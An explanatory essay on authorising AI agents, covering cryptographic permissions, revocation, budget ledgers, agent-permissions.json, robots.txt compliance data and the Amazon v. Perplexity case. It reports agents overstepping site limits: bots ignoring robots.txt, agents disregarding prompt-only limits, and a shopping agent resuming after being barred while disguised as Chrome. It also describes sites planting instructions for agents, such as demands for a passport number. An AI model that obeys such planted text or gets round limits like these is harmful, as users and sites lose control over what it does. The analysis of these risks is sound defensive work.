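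Plain language also makes disputes harder to settle. If the hotel's model interprets $600 as covering the room and the bank's model interprets it as covering the room and tax, neither the hotel nor the bank can prove the other wrong. For that reason, Madhira excludes such guesswork from the final decision. When software can't match a term with certainty, it has to refuse and give a reason, and people or other systems can resolve the problem separately.

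Models are more useful before anyone signs, when they can draft a rule for the traveller to review, as in South and colleagues' scheme. A model could write the rule in standard terms and ask her about anything that doesn't fit. Ordinary software could then turn the finished rule into the text she approves. In the Alibaba example, this would have prevented the slip from November to December, and the user could have seen that the rule contained no date. A model could also draft the table that links a hotel's fields to the shared terms. An engineer would review the table once, so the system wouldn't have to rely on a model at every booking.

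Review takes time as well. Lee and Lee say that an agent may draft a policy, but only a person should be able to put it into effect. They estimate that a central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. A traveller has only her own permission to review, but she may approve it without much thought.

Some of her wishes can stay in plain language, because a misreading would do little harm. If the hotel's model gets "a quiet room, away from the lift" wrong, she may sleep badly. But the $600 limit and the ban on disclosing her passport number should be written in terms that ordinary software can check, and nothing in the plain-language part should be able to change them.

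## Checking that a permission is current without learning whose it is

A hotel may understand every term in a traveller's permission and still need to check that it is valid when her agent asks for a room at three in the morning. The hotel could ask someone who knows her, such as her bank, but then the bank would learn which hotel she is considering, and the hotel might learn who she is. Cryptography can prevent both, though it often makes permissions harder to withdraw and their use harder to count.

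### Showing the limit and hiding the name

A pseudonymous identifier replaces the traveller's name with a number that means nothing to the hotel. The number can be different at each hotel, like the labels that a provider can assign to its agents. Her software could compute it from a secret key and the hotel's address, for example as HMAC(secret, "hotel.example"), using the same function as macaroons. The pseudonym hides who she is only if nothing else in the request identifies her, such as an attached permission with her name on it.

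Selective disclosure lets her show some fields of a signed permission and withhold the rest. In one common method, her bank adds a random string to each field, such as the name or "limit: $600", hashes each result, and signs only the list of hashes. To show the limit, the agent sends the hotel that field with its random string, and the hotel computes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. The name appears in the list only as a hash, and the hotel can't find it by hashing guesses because it doesn't have the random string added to the name.

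The hotel now knows her exact ceiling, which she would rather keep private. AP2 avoids this by having her wallet compare the ceiling with the price, but this reveals to the wallet which hotel she chose. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the ceiling from the hotel without involving the wallet.

### What the prover and the verifier each hold

A zero-knowledge proof convinces one party, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the facts that make it true. For instance, a person can prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth (Saavedra Martinez, 2026, *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*).

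In the hotel example, the agent is the prover and holds the whole permission, including the traveller's name, the $600 limit and the bank's signature. The hotel is the verifier and has the bank's public key, the $540 price and a random number it has just chosen. The agent's software sends the hotel a proof of the statement "I know a permission, signed by this bank, whose limit *L* is at least $540 and which has not expired". The proof incorporates the hotel's random number, so an eavesdropper can't reuse it for another booking.

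Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes a method for account balances that the software can also use to prove that *L* is at least 540 without revealing *L*. The software computes *L* − 540 = 60 and writes the result in binary as 111100 (32 + 16 + 8 + 4). It then proves, without revealing the digits, that each one is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference between the signed limit and the price. Such a sum can't be negative, so no set of binary digits could produce the −40 that a $500 limit would give.

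One proof reveals only that the limit is at least $540, but the hotel could ask for more proofs. If the agent can prove that the limit is at least $570 but not that it is at least $610, the hotel knows that the limit is in between. By halving the range each time, the hotel could find any whole-dollar limit from $1 to $1,024 in ten attempts. The agent should therefore send a proof only for a room it has decided to book.

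### A prototype that hides the permission

In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) built a prototype in which an agent proves to a gateway (the software that guards a service) that its request satisfies a policy. They want each proof to tie together the agent, the exact request, its circumstances and its compliance with the policy. If the proof left out the request, for example, an agent could use a proof about a cheap room to book an expensive one.

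The prototype proves that the agent knows private data meeting three conditions:

```
Poseidon(secret, random number) = the agent's public identifier
SHA256(plan)                    = the public fingerprint of the plan
Policy(attributes, plan)        = true
```

Poseidon and SHA256 are hash functions. The agent holds the secret, the random number, the plan and the private attributes, which could include a spending limit. The gateway receives the proof, the identifier, the fingerprint, a time and a nonce. As in Visa's protocol, the gateway has to reject repeated nonces itself, because a proof can't show whether the agent has already used it.

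The planned tests include a valid request and several kinds of invalid request, such as those with a wrong secret, a substituted identifier, an altered fingerprint, attributes that break the policy or a reused nonce. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández say these cases are not a complete security evaluation. They also timed 20 runs of a single configuration on one computer. On average, preparing the private data took 61.9 milliseconds, producing the proof took 351.9 and checking it took 309.4. The proof was 805 bytes long. These times include starting the program from the command line, so a gateway that keeps its software running should be faster. Even so, the three steps together took less than three-quarters of a second on average, which is quick enough for a hotel booking.

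The prototype's biggest gap for the hotel is that none of the three conditions requires the bank or the traveller to have signed the private attributes. Unless the policy itself sets the limit, an agent could enter a limit of $900 and correctly prove that $900 covers the room. The hotel would need a fourth condition, that someone it trusts has signed the limit.

The prototype also doesn't yet check the circumstances of a request, and engineers have to recompile the program to change the policy. It handles one agent and one gateway, not a chain of agents. No independent party has audited the cryptography, which depends on a trusted setup and wouldn't withstand an attack by a quantum computer.

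A valid proof also doesn't show that the agent's software then followed the approved plan. The hotel can partly check this itself, since it makes the booking. If the plan is a single booking, the hotel can compute the fingerprint of the booking it is about to make and compare it with the fingerprint in the proof.

### Preventing two visits from being linked

In the prototype, the gateway sees the agent's public identifier. If that identifier never changes, hotels can use it to match their records of the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, therefore treats selective disclosure and unlinkability as separate benefits of zero-knowledge proofs.

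Selective disclosure with signed hashes has the same weakness, because the bank's signature is the same string at every hotel. If hotels in Lyon and Turin both receive it and the traveller shows her passport in Lyon, the hotel there can connect her name with the Turin booking.

Blind signatures avoid this because the issuer signs a message without seeing it. The agent's software picks a random message, disguises it with a second random number and sends it to the issuer. The issuer signs the disguised message, and the software removes the disguise. Here is an example with tiny numbers, where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33:

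```
public key: 3, mod 33          issuer's private key: 7
message: 4                     disguise: 2

sent to issuer:   4 × 2^3  = 32          (mod 33)
issuer signs:     32^7     = 32          (mod 33)
disguise removed: 32 ÷ 2   = 16          (mod 33)
hotel checks:     16^3     = 4, the message (mod 33)
```

The issuer saw only 32, so it can't recognise the message 4 or the signature 16 when the hotel receives them. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

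An issuer that can't see the message can't write a spending limit into it. It could instead use a different key for each kind of permission, such as one for "one room, up to $600" and another for "one room, up to $800". The traveller is then anonymous only among people with the same kind of permission. The hotel learns little about her if 10,000 people have the $600 version, but the key identifies her if she is the only one with a limit of $613. This is another argument for a short list of standard permissions.

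Anonymous credentials are more flexible, because the holder can use one credential many times without anyone being able to link the uses. In Cloudflare's tests of one design, ARC, the server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 separate tokens of an older type. Each use took the holder and the checker about 0.74 milliseconds each. But checking an ARC credential requires the issuer's private key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites that use Cloudflare. An independent hotel would need a version that anyone can check, which takes more computation.

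Unlinkable credentials also don't help if the agent pays with the same card everywhere or always connects from the same network address.

### How long a stolen permission keeps working

A proof can establish that the traveller's bank signed a permission last week, but she may have cancelled it a minute ago. The simplest remedy is a short expiry time. Suppose the bank issues permissions that last five minutes and stops renewing them when she cancels. A thief who copies a permission but can't renew it can use it for five minutes at most, even if nobody notices the theft. But an agent working for eight hours needs 96 permissions in a row, and it has to stop if the bank's server goes down for more than five minutes.

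Permissions can last longer with a status list. The issuer publishes a row of binary digits, one for each permission, and changes a digit from 0 to 1 when someone withdraws that permission. Each permission states its position in the row. The draft standard *Token Status List (TSL)* (Bormann, Bastian and Looker, 2026), which the IETF's steering group reviewed in January, puts the list at a public address where the hotel or the holder can fetch it. A list for a million permissions takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. A hotel would probably keep a copy for a while rather than download the list for every booking.

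Suppose the hotel keeps its copy for 24 hours. It downloads the list at 2:00, and at 2:01 the traveller reports that someone has stolen her permission. The hotel won't see the change until 2:00 the next day, so the thief has almost 24 hours after her report, about 288 times as long as under the five-minute expiry. He also has whatever time passed before she noticed. If she takes time *d* to report the theft, the issuer takes time *p* to update the list and the hotel keeps its copy for time *c*, the longest the permission can keep working is

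*d* + *p* + *c*

unless it expires first. If she reports the theft after three hours and the issuer takes ten minutes, that comes to 27 hours and 10 minutes.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the check to the risk. A business could rely on a stored status for a small payment to a familiar payee, but would have to make a live check for a new payee, a large sum or an irreversible payment. This is a sensible compromise for a company that pays the same suppliers every month. It helps the traveller less, because most of the hotels her agent finds will be new payees.

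### What a live check tells the issuer

In a live check, the hotel sends the permission's number to the issuer and asks whether it is still valid. The issuer's server can record each question. If the traveller's agent uses the same permission for several errands, the record might look like this:

```
03:01   permission 83   Hotel A
03:04   permission 83   Hotel B
09:30   permission 83   a cancer clinic
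```

The issuer knows who holds permission 83, so it now knows where her agent has been, including places where the agent bought nothing. Hiding her name from the hotels doesn't stop the issuer from learning this.

A status list reveals much less, because each business downloads the whole list and looks up one position privately. The issuer learns only that Hotel A was checking one of a million permissions. However, an issuer that wanted to track the traveller could put her permission alone on a separate list, at an address it gave to nobody else. Her agent can prevent this by downloading the list itself and passing a copy to the hotel. The issuer signs and dates the list, so the hotel can check that the copy is genuine and recent without contacting the issuer.

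But the position in the list is also a fixed number, so two hotels that both look up position 83 can link her visits. The issuer could give her a batch of single-use permissions, each with a different position. Alternatively, the agent could prove that its position contains a 0 without revealing the position. Saavedra Martinez wants status checks to hide both who a credential is about and who is checking it, and would keep the keys used to withdraw credentials separate so that they don't link transactions.

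Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes a design that doesn't need a status list. After each visit, a service acting for the website gives the visitor's software an updated credential for the next one. To cut off an abusive visitor, the service withholds the update. It never learns who the visitor is and can't link the visits. Because the website decides whether to renew, the design protects the hotel against a bad agent but doesn't let the traveller cancel her own agent's permission.

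### Withdrawing one link in a chain

Withdrawing a permission is more complicated if agents have passed it on. Suppose the traveller's trip planner, agent A, and her expenses assistant, agent B, both authorise agent C to make bookings, and C authorises agent D to make the payments. If she then withdraws the permission A gave C, both C and D should keep working because C still has authority from B.

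Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents that someone can get to from the original principal by following valid links in the network *G*. If she withdraws link *e*, the agents that lose authority are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

An agent loses its authority only if every route to it used the withdrawn link. This rule assumes that one valid route is enough, so it would be wrong for a permission that needs approval from both A and B.

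Simpler methods can cancel too much authority or too little. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of agent workflow and input, 20 times each. They selected 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent had another valid source of authority. Their rule kept the agent working in all 320, while a method that cancels everything below the withdrawn link cut it off every time. Another method, which cancels only within one company's systems, left agents authorized in all 880 cases where authority should also have ended at another company. The workflows were controlled, so the results show how the methods fail but not how often they fail in practice.

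Withdrawing several links at once can also cause errors. If the traveller withdraws A's link to C and B's link to C, software that checks each withdrawal separately will count the other link as a remaining source for C both times. In tests on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random networks, this method missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

VERA lets a business check the result from signed evidence without asking a central server, but it doesn't notify the business of a withdrawal. In networks of 200 to 2,000 agents, the evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full signed record, so the business would see much of who had delegated to whom. Anonymous credentials that people can delegate would hide this from the business. *PCC* (2026) points out that earlier designs still reveal the length and structure of the delegation chain to the holder, or to any outside service that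 the holder pays to compute the proofs.

Withdrawing every permission in the chain may still not stop the work. Suppose C places a temporary hold on a room at 2:00, and the hotel's system turns holds into bookings at 3:00 without rechecking the permission. If the traveller cancels at 2:30, the booking still goes through. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a simulation of this kind of late action. The action went through in both runs that relied on cancelling the task, and in one where the issuer had withdrawn the authority but the service receiving the action had no barrier against it. When the issuer had withdrawn the authority and the service had a barrier, the service blocked the action in both runs, including after a restart and when an outdated process tried again.

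The system needs evidence from every service involved before it reports that authority has ended. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the system waits. The hotel should therefore check the permission when it confirms the booking, even if it already checked when it placed the hold.

### One permission shown to two hotels

Checking that a permission is current doesn't prevent copies of an agent from each using it. If two copies of the traveller's agent each book a $540 room at different hotels at the same moment, both hotels see an unexpired permission and a status of 0, and she could owe $1,080.

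Single-use tokens solve this only if both hotels check the same record of used tokens. If each hotel keeps its own list, both will accept the same token. The bank could issue a token that is valid at only one named hotel, but then the bank would know where she is going. ARC doesn't help either, because it limits how many times a credential can be used at each site, and the traveller needs one limit that covers all sites.

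Anonymous Credit Tokens, another design that Cloudflare describes, comes closer. The credential contains a hidden balance, say 600 credits. When the agent spends 540, the server checks that the balance is large enough, marks the old credential as used and issues a new one with 60 credits, without learning the balance. An agent can't spend the same credential twice at once, because it has to wait for the new one. But both hotels would have to use the same service, and again the service that checks the credential needs the issuer's private key.

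Blackburn and colleagues rely on a ledger that reserves part of the budget before anyone pays. The central step is short:

```
if remaining >= amount:
    remaining = remaining - amount
```

The ledger has to carry out both lines as one indivisible ("atomic") step. Otherwise it could check two requests against the old balance before either had changed it. In the paper's example, a company's procurement agent has $5,000 left for the month and makes two $4,000 requests at the same time. The ledger reserves money for one and refuses the other. For the approved request, the system then issues a credential that lasts seconds to minutes and works once, for that exact payment. If the payment times out, the software has to find out whether it went through before trying again.

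This would stop the traveller's second booking. It could also stop a legitimate one, because if the first hotel never confirms, her money stays reserved until the hold expires. The ledger's operator also learns a lot about her spending. Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which developed the system, and their paper describes the design without measuring its performance. Zhou and Zhang mention another system that keeps shared budgets, Bounded Agents, but note that its guarantee assumes the software decides on requests one at a time.

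Hotels that can't consult a shared ledger can at least identify the culprit afterwards, using an idea from research on electronic cash. The token hides the holder's identity number *I* and a random number *r*. Each hotel picks a number *x*, and the agent has to answer with

*y* = *I* + *rx*

and prove that the answer is correct. One answer doesn't reveal *I*, because many pairs of *I* and *r* would fit it. Two answers do. If the agent answers 15 when *x* is 2 and 27 when *x* is 5, subtracting one equation from the other gives 3*r* = 12, so *r* is 4 and *I* is 7. An honest traveller stays anonymous, and someone who uses a permission twice loses that protection. The hotels only find out once they compare records, by which time both rooms may have stood empty. The method would also expose a traveller whose agent was copied by a thief, so the double use is a reason to investigate and doesn't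 prove that she cheated.

### Anonymity and redress

The main objection to anonymous permissions is that people need to know who harmed them. If an anonymous agent reserves twenty rooms and nobody turns up, the hotel can't bill or sue anyone, or warn other hotels. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft, describes a way for agents to prove they are legitimate without identifying themselves. The method supports neither lists of banned agents nor audits of what agents have done, and the draft acknowledges that any control that depends on knowing the abuser's identity is incompatible with anonymity. People who can't be traced may also take less care over the limits they set for their agents.

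Some remedies can stop further abuse without a name, but they don't recover the hotel's money. The hotel only has to recognise a credential or have someone refuse to renew it. Cloudflare notes that in a simple version of this, the server has to decide from a single request whether to block someone, although attacks may only become apparent over many. Withdrawing the credential would also shut its holder out of every other site where it works. A hidden balance is more forgiving, because a server can deduct more for suspicious requests and let the holder run out of credit gradually.

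One way to keep legal redress is to disclose the traveller's identity only on a court order. Her agent would attach her name in encrypted form, with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the name her bank verified. The hotel couldn't read the name. A separate organisation would hold the decryption key, or several could each hold part of it to make abuse harder. The scheme suits serious fraud much better than an unpaid $540 room, since getting the order could easily cost more than the room. It also creates a way to unmask every traveller, which governments and hackers will want to use.

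A deposit or insurance can compensate the hotel without revealing the traveller's name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance, because in automated finance a single bad decision can drain a fund before anyone has time to settle a dispute. It also calls for a responsible human behind each agent. For the hotel, a $540 deposit would cover a guest who never arrives. If this happens once in 200 bookings, insurance would cost about $2.70 a booking before the insurer's expenses. But somebody has to decide whether the hotel may keep the deposit, and the traveller needs a way to argue her side without giving her name. Deposits also exclude people who can't afford them, and a deposit large enough for a hotel room would be far too small to cover the harm from an agent leaking a company's customer records.

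The provider could also take responsibility for its agents. Mozilla suggests that either an agent carry its user's credentials, so that the user loses access if the agent misbehaves, or the company that operates the agent vouch for it. Cloudflare expects AI platforms to limit how many tokens each user gets, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that hands out too many. But a provider's lost reputation doesn't compensate the hotel, so the provider would also have to promise to pay.

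That promise requires the hotel to know which provider made it. Mozilla's design hides which organisation vouched for a visitor, since that alone can reveal a lot about someone. It uses encrypted statistics to show a website which organisations vouch for too many abusers, but those statistics wouldn't tell a hotel which provider owes it $540 for a particular booking. For bookings it seems better to reveal the provider and hide the customer. Naming a provider with a million customers reveals little about any one of them. The provider can pay the hotel, then recover the money from the traveller, whose name it already has. However, it could also keep a record of every place her agent had been.

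## Notices addressed to agents and whether agents obey them

A hotel can also set limits on the traveller's agent. It may welcome agents that compare prices but want a person to confirm any prepaid booking. It can't arrange this with every agent in advance, so it has to publish a notice that any agent can read when it contacts the hotel.

Publishing a notice is in some ways easier than publishing the traveller's permission. An agent that fetches the notice from the hotel's own web address, over an encrypted connection, knows which site published it and gets the current version, so the hotel doesn't have to sign anything. The hotel also has no reason to hide its name. But the agent still has to understand the notice, and the hotel has to hope that the agent will follow it.

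### From robots.txt to rules for agents

Since 1994, websites have published rules for visiting software in a text file called robots.txt, which has a fixed address on every site. A hotel's file might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot      # OpenAI's crawler for training data
Disallow: /             # may fetch nothing

User-agent: *           # every other bot
Disallow: /book/        # may fetch all but the booking pages
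```

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. A well-behaved crawler reads the lines addressed to it in a site's robots.txt file and skips the pages they list, but nothing forces it to. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, attribute the file's success to how little work it takes. A site owner only has to write a few lines of text, and crawler developers already know how to read them. Search engines also wanted roughly what site owners wanted, so the big ones had little reason to ignore the file.

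The file mostly controls which addresses a bot may fetch. The hotel can't use it to say that an agent may fill in the booking form but must ask a person before paying. According to Marro and colleagues, many site owners therefore block everything that looks automated, which shuts out the traveller's agent along with the bots that overload their servers.

Sites often block bots without publishing any rule. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) visited 10,000 popular sites with an ordinary browser name and then with the names of two Anthropic bots. At least 1,433 of the sites blocked the bots, but only 35 of those named them in robots.txt. At nearly all the others, a bot that read the file would have found no line naming it and still been blocked.

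### How agent-permissions.json works

Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, for agents that click, type and submit forms. An agent looks for it at a fixed address, "/.well-known/agent-permissions.json". A single page can also link to its own version, which replaces the general file for that page. The main part of the hotel's file might look like this:

```
"resource_rules": [
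  { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*",
    "allowed": true },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#hold-room",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
      { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#prepaid-booking",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": ".staff-only",
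    "allowed": false }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Reserve rooms in bulk." }
]
```

The verb gives the kind of interaction, such as reading, clicking or submitting a form. The selector identifies the part of the page the rule covers, using the notation web designers use to style pages. Here "#hold-room" is one particular button, ".staff-only" is every element with that label, and "*" is everything. Modifiers add conditions. In this example, an agent may hold at most ten rooms an hour (3,600 seconds), and it needs a person's confirmation before it submits the prepaid booking form. Other modifiers can limit the times of day when an agent may act or how many things it does at once.

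The action guidelines are ordinary sentences, each with a label such as "MUST NOT" or "SHOULD". They cover behaviour that the hotel can't tie to one button. The file also contains its version and date, and can list any interface the hotel has built for software. Marro and colleagues want agents to use such an interface whenever there is one, because it breaks less often than a page designed for people.

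The rules depend on the page's code. If the hotel's web designer renames "prepaid-booking" to "pay-now" and forgets to update the file, the confirmation rule no longer matches anything. Marro and colleagues wrote a tool that crawls a site and turns plain instructions, such as a ban on opening accounts, into rules with the right selectors. A hotel could run it after every redesign.

Marro and colleagues point out that harm often comes from scale, since one automated form submission is harmless but hundreds a second can bring down a server. Rate limits addressed to agents don't fully solve this, because each agent's software can count only its own clicks. If a thousand agents each obey the limit of ten holds an hour, the hotel could still get 10,000 in an hour, so it needs its own count as well.

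The format also lets an agent ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so developers can add new kinds of rule without breaking older agents. A new kind of restriction from the hotel may therefore have no effect on older agents, even obedient ones. Macaroons and the Agent Authorization Envelope, by contrast, generally make software refuse when it meets an unknown limit.

### Rules for software and rules for a model

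Many agents operate a browser through a driver, a program that carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model chooses. Marro and colleagues wrote a library that lets the driver check the resource rules before each step. If the model tries to click a ".staff-only" button, the driver refuses, even if the model missed or misread the rule. The confirmation rule is nearly as easy to apply, because the driver can pause until the traveller responds. The hotel sees only the submitted form, so it has to trust that the driver followed the rules.

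No driver can check a guideline like "Reserve rooms in bulk", because someone has to decide whether three rooms for a family count as bulk. The library passes such guidelines to the model as part of its prompt, and Marro and colleagues accept that this can't guarantee compliance. They didn't measure how often models comply. In the tool-restriction tests described earlier, agents often ignored limits that were only in the prompt, and a sentence in a stranger's file is unlikely to work better than one in the agent's own instructions.

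A dishonest site can also use the guidelines to address the model directly. A hotel could write that agents "MUST" enter the guest's passport number before viewing prices. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted, keep it separate from the user's task and restrict which parts of it can affect critical actions. They argue that the file adds no fundamentally new danger, since agents already read hostile web pages. The text itself adds none, but attackers have more reason to put instructions in a file that developers build agents to obey than in a hotel review.

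One safeguard would be to let the file restrict what an agent can do but never expand it. This works well for resource rules. A dishonest hotel could use them to stop agents clicking on its cheapest room, but it could do the same by leaving that room off the page. Guidelines are harder to limit this way, because the model has to read a sentence before anyone knows whether it restricts the agent or gives it a new task.

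Developers have some reason to support the file, because sites may be less likely to block agents that follow it. If the common agent libraries check it by default, ignoring it will take deliberate effort. Marro and colleagues expect the file to appeal mainly to shops, booking sites and others that earn money by providing a service. A site that relies on advertising loses revenue even when an agent follows all the rules, because the agent doesn't look at the adverts.

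Agents also have to fetch the file before they can obey it. A similar format, llms.txt, gives language models a short guide to a site, but PPC Land (2026) cites data showing that 97% of these files get no requests from AI.

### How often bots obey robots.txt

The available measurements concern robots.txt, the older file. In a controlled study in 2025, researchers tested three versions of it and recorded how 130 self-declared bots behaved over 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Bots that analyse how sites rank in search results complied the most. Search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, despite their reputation for obeying the file, and AI assistants and AI scrapers came in between.

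Because the researchers changed the rules themselves, the results are good evidence that the strictness of the rules affects compliance. They are weaker evidence about particular companies, since any bot can use another's name. The researchers attributed some violations recorded under the names of normally obedient bots to impostors. Bots that pose as ordinary browsers wouldn't appear among the 130.

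Liu and colleagues set up two websites, one with a robots.txt file that barred all bots and one with a file that barred AI bots by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted over six months, and seven of them obeyed the files. ByteDance's crawler read the file but did not obey it. ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without reading the file, although the team had not requested the visit.

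In November 2024 the team also asked AI assistants to open the sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read the file and stayed out. But apps in ChatGPT's store relied on 23 crawlers run by other companies, and only one of these read the file and obeyed it. Twenty never fetched it. The hotel may well get visits from similar agents built by small developers it has never heard of.

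This design shows clearly what each crawler did, because the researchers knew which visits they had caused. But two small test sites can't show how often crawlers break the rules across the web, and some of the companies have changed their policies since.

TollBit has figures from many more sites, but it also sells publishers tools for controlling and charging AI bots, so it benefits if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work. TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026) reports that about 30% of AI bots' page fetches in late 2025 violated robots.txt, and gives a rate of 42% for ChatGPT-User. TollBit calls the 42% a non-compliance rate for disallowed content, while Digiday describes it as the share of the bot's fetches that went to sites that had blocked it. On Digiday's reading, a bot that many sites block would have a high rate even if it behaved no worse than others.

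TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites, according to PPC Land. The earlier figure is a share of fetches rather than fetchers, and the new one covers only Europe, so comparing them doesn't show that violations have halved. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's bot and You.com's bot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

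A bot can also appear to obey the rules because few sites forbid it. Only 9% of European sites in the report barred Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, even if the bot's operator has said publicly that it doesn't consider the rule binding.

All these measurements are about fetching pages, so the hotel can't use them to learn whether an agent that reads "ask a person before paying" will ask. For a booking, that matters much more than whether the agent opened the wrong page.

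### Fetches that a user asked for

Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a bot fetches a page because a user asked a question. PPC Land and TollBit report these written positions:

| Company | Page fetcher | Position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules may not apply, because a user starts the visit |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally ignores the rules, for the same reason |
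| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Same position as OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows the rules |

In December 2025, OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User complied with robots.txt, a year after Liu's team observed the bot obeying it. Google added Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026.

Supporters of an exemption from robots.txt argue that browsers don't check the file when a person opens a page, and an agent working for that person is doing the browser's job. TollBit replies that when someone asks for the best laptop deal, the agent may pick 50 review sites to visit, which looks a lot like crawling.

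The strength of a site's objection depends on why it wrote the rule. If it wanted to protect its server, 50 fetches are the same burden whoever asked for them. If it wanted to keep its articles out of training data, one fetch for one reader may do little harm, provided the company doesn't keep the text. A publisher that depends on visitors has a stronger complaint. TollBit says the click-through rate from AI services to publishers' sites fell from 0.8% to 0.27% during 2025.

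Strict obedience can also go wrong. The hotel may have added the "/book/" line to its file years ago to keep half-finished booking forms out of search results. An agent that obeys the line can't book a room, even though the hotel would gladly sell it one. The exemption would give the better result here, but only by luck, because the agent can't tell an old rule meant for search engines from a deliberate refusal. A file written for agents could make the difference clear.

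Google-Agent at least identifies itself by name in each request, and Google publishes its network addresses and is experimenting with Web Bot Auth signatures. Sites can therefore block it. Cloudflare has made such blocking easier by offering separate controls for search, training and agents. PPC Land reports that, for sites joining on or after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents and training crawlers by default on pages with adverts.

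Blocking can also harm the site that does it. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who used robots.txt to bar AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If a site bars both OpenAI's search crawler and ChatGPT-User, it disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, because OpenAI honours the block on its search crawler, but ChatGPT-User may still visit.

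### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns an agent that users had authorized to act on Amazon's site but Amazon had prohibited. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon says it warned Perplexity at least five times from November 2024. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says that the companies agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

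Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and so obtains information. A company that sues under it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that don't look at Amazon's advertising.

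On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity, whatever its customers had allowed. On this view, a customer can't let an agent into her account if the site objects. The Ninth Circuit paused the ban about a week later, so Comet could keep shopping during the appeal.

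On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban altogether, deciding that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The court held that access means entering the computer system itself and that, under the law, only a person can do it. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so that person was the user, and the assistant was her tool. The court didn't decide whose permission counts.

The judges distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They also applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. They were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence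 of harm, such as its argument that the assistant might not find customers the best price.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the district court because the ruling dealt only with the temporary ban.

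The court's reasoning about access did not depend on whether the agent identified itself. An agent built the same way would still have been the user's tool if it had identified itself, so the ruling gives providers little reason to identify their agents.

How the agent connected was decisive. Cooley warns that an AI company may still be the one accessing a site if its servers contact the site directly or if it has more control over the agent. The traveller's agent may be in that position if it runs on the provider's servers while her laptop is closed, because those servers then contact the hotel without going through her computer.

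The court also left open claims based on contract and on tort, which covers wrongs such as interfering with someone's property. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the case with one from 2007. In that case, Ticketmaster won on several grounds against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats, even though, as Goldman reads the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves. Amazon might succeed against Perplexity in a similar way.

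Amazon might also take action against its own customers, since the court said in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Goldman warns that if sites can enforce any restriction they publish, people could get into serious legal trouble by visiting a site without researching its rules. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon up when it had made its refusal clear.

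### When the traveller says yes and the hotel says no

In Hohfeld's terms, the traveller can release her agent from a duty to her, but not from a duty that she or the provider owes the hotel. The agent should therefore do only what both the traveller and the hotel allow. If she permits it to search, hold a room and prepay, but the hotel permits agents only to search and hold, the agent can hold a room and leave the payment until she wakes up.

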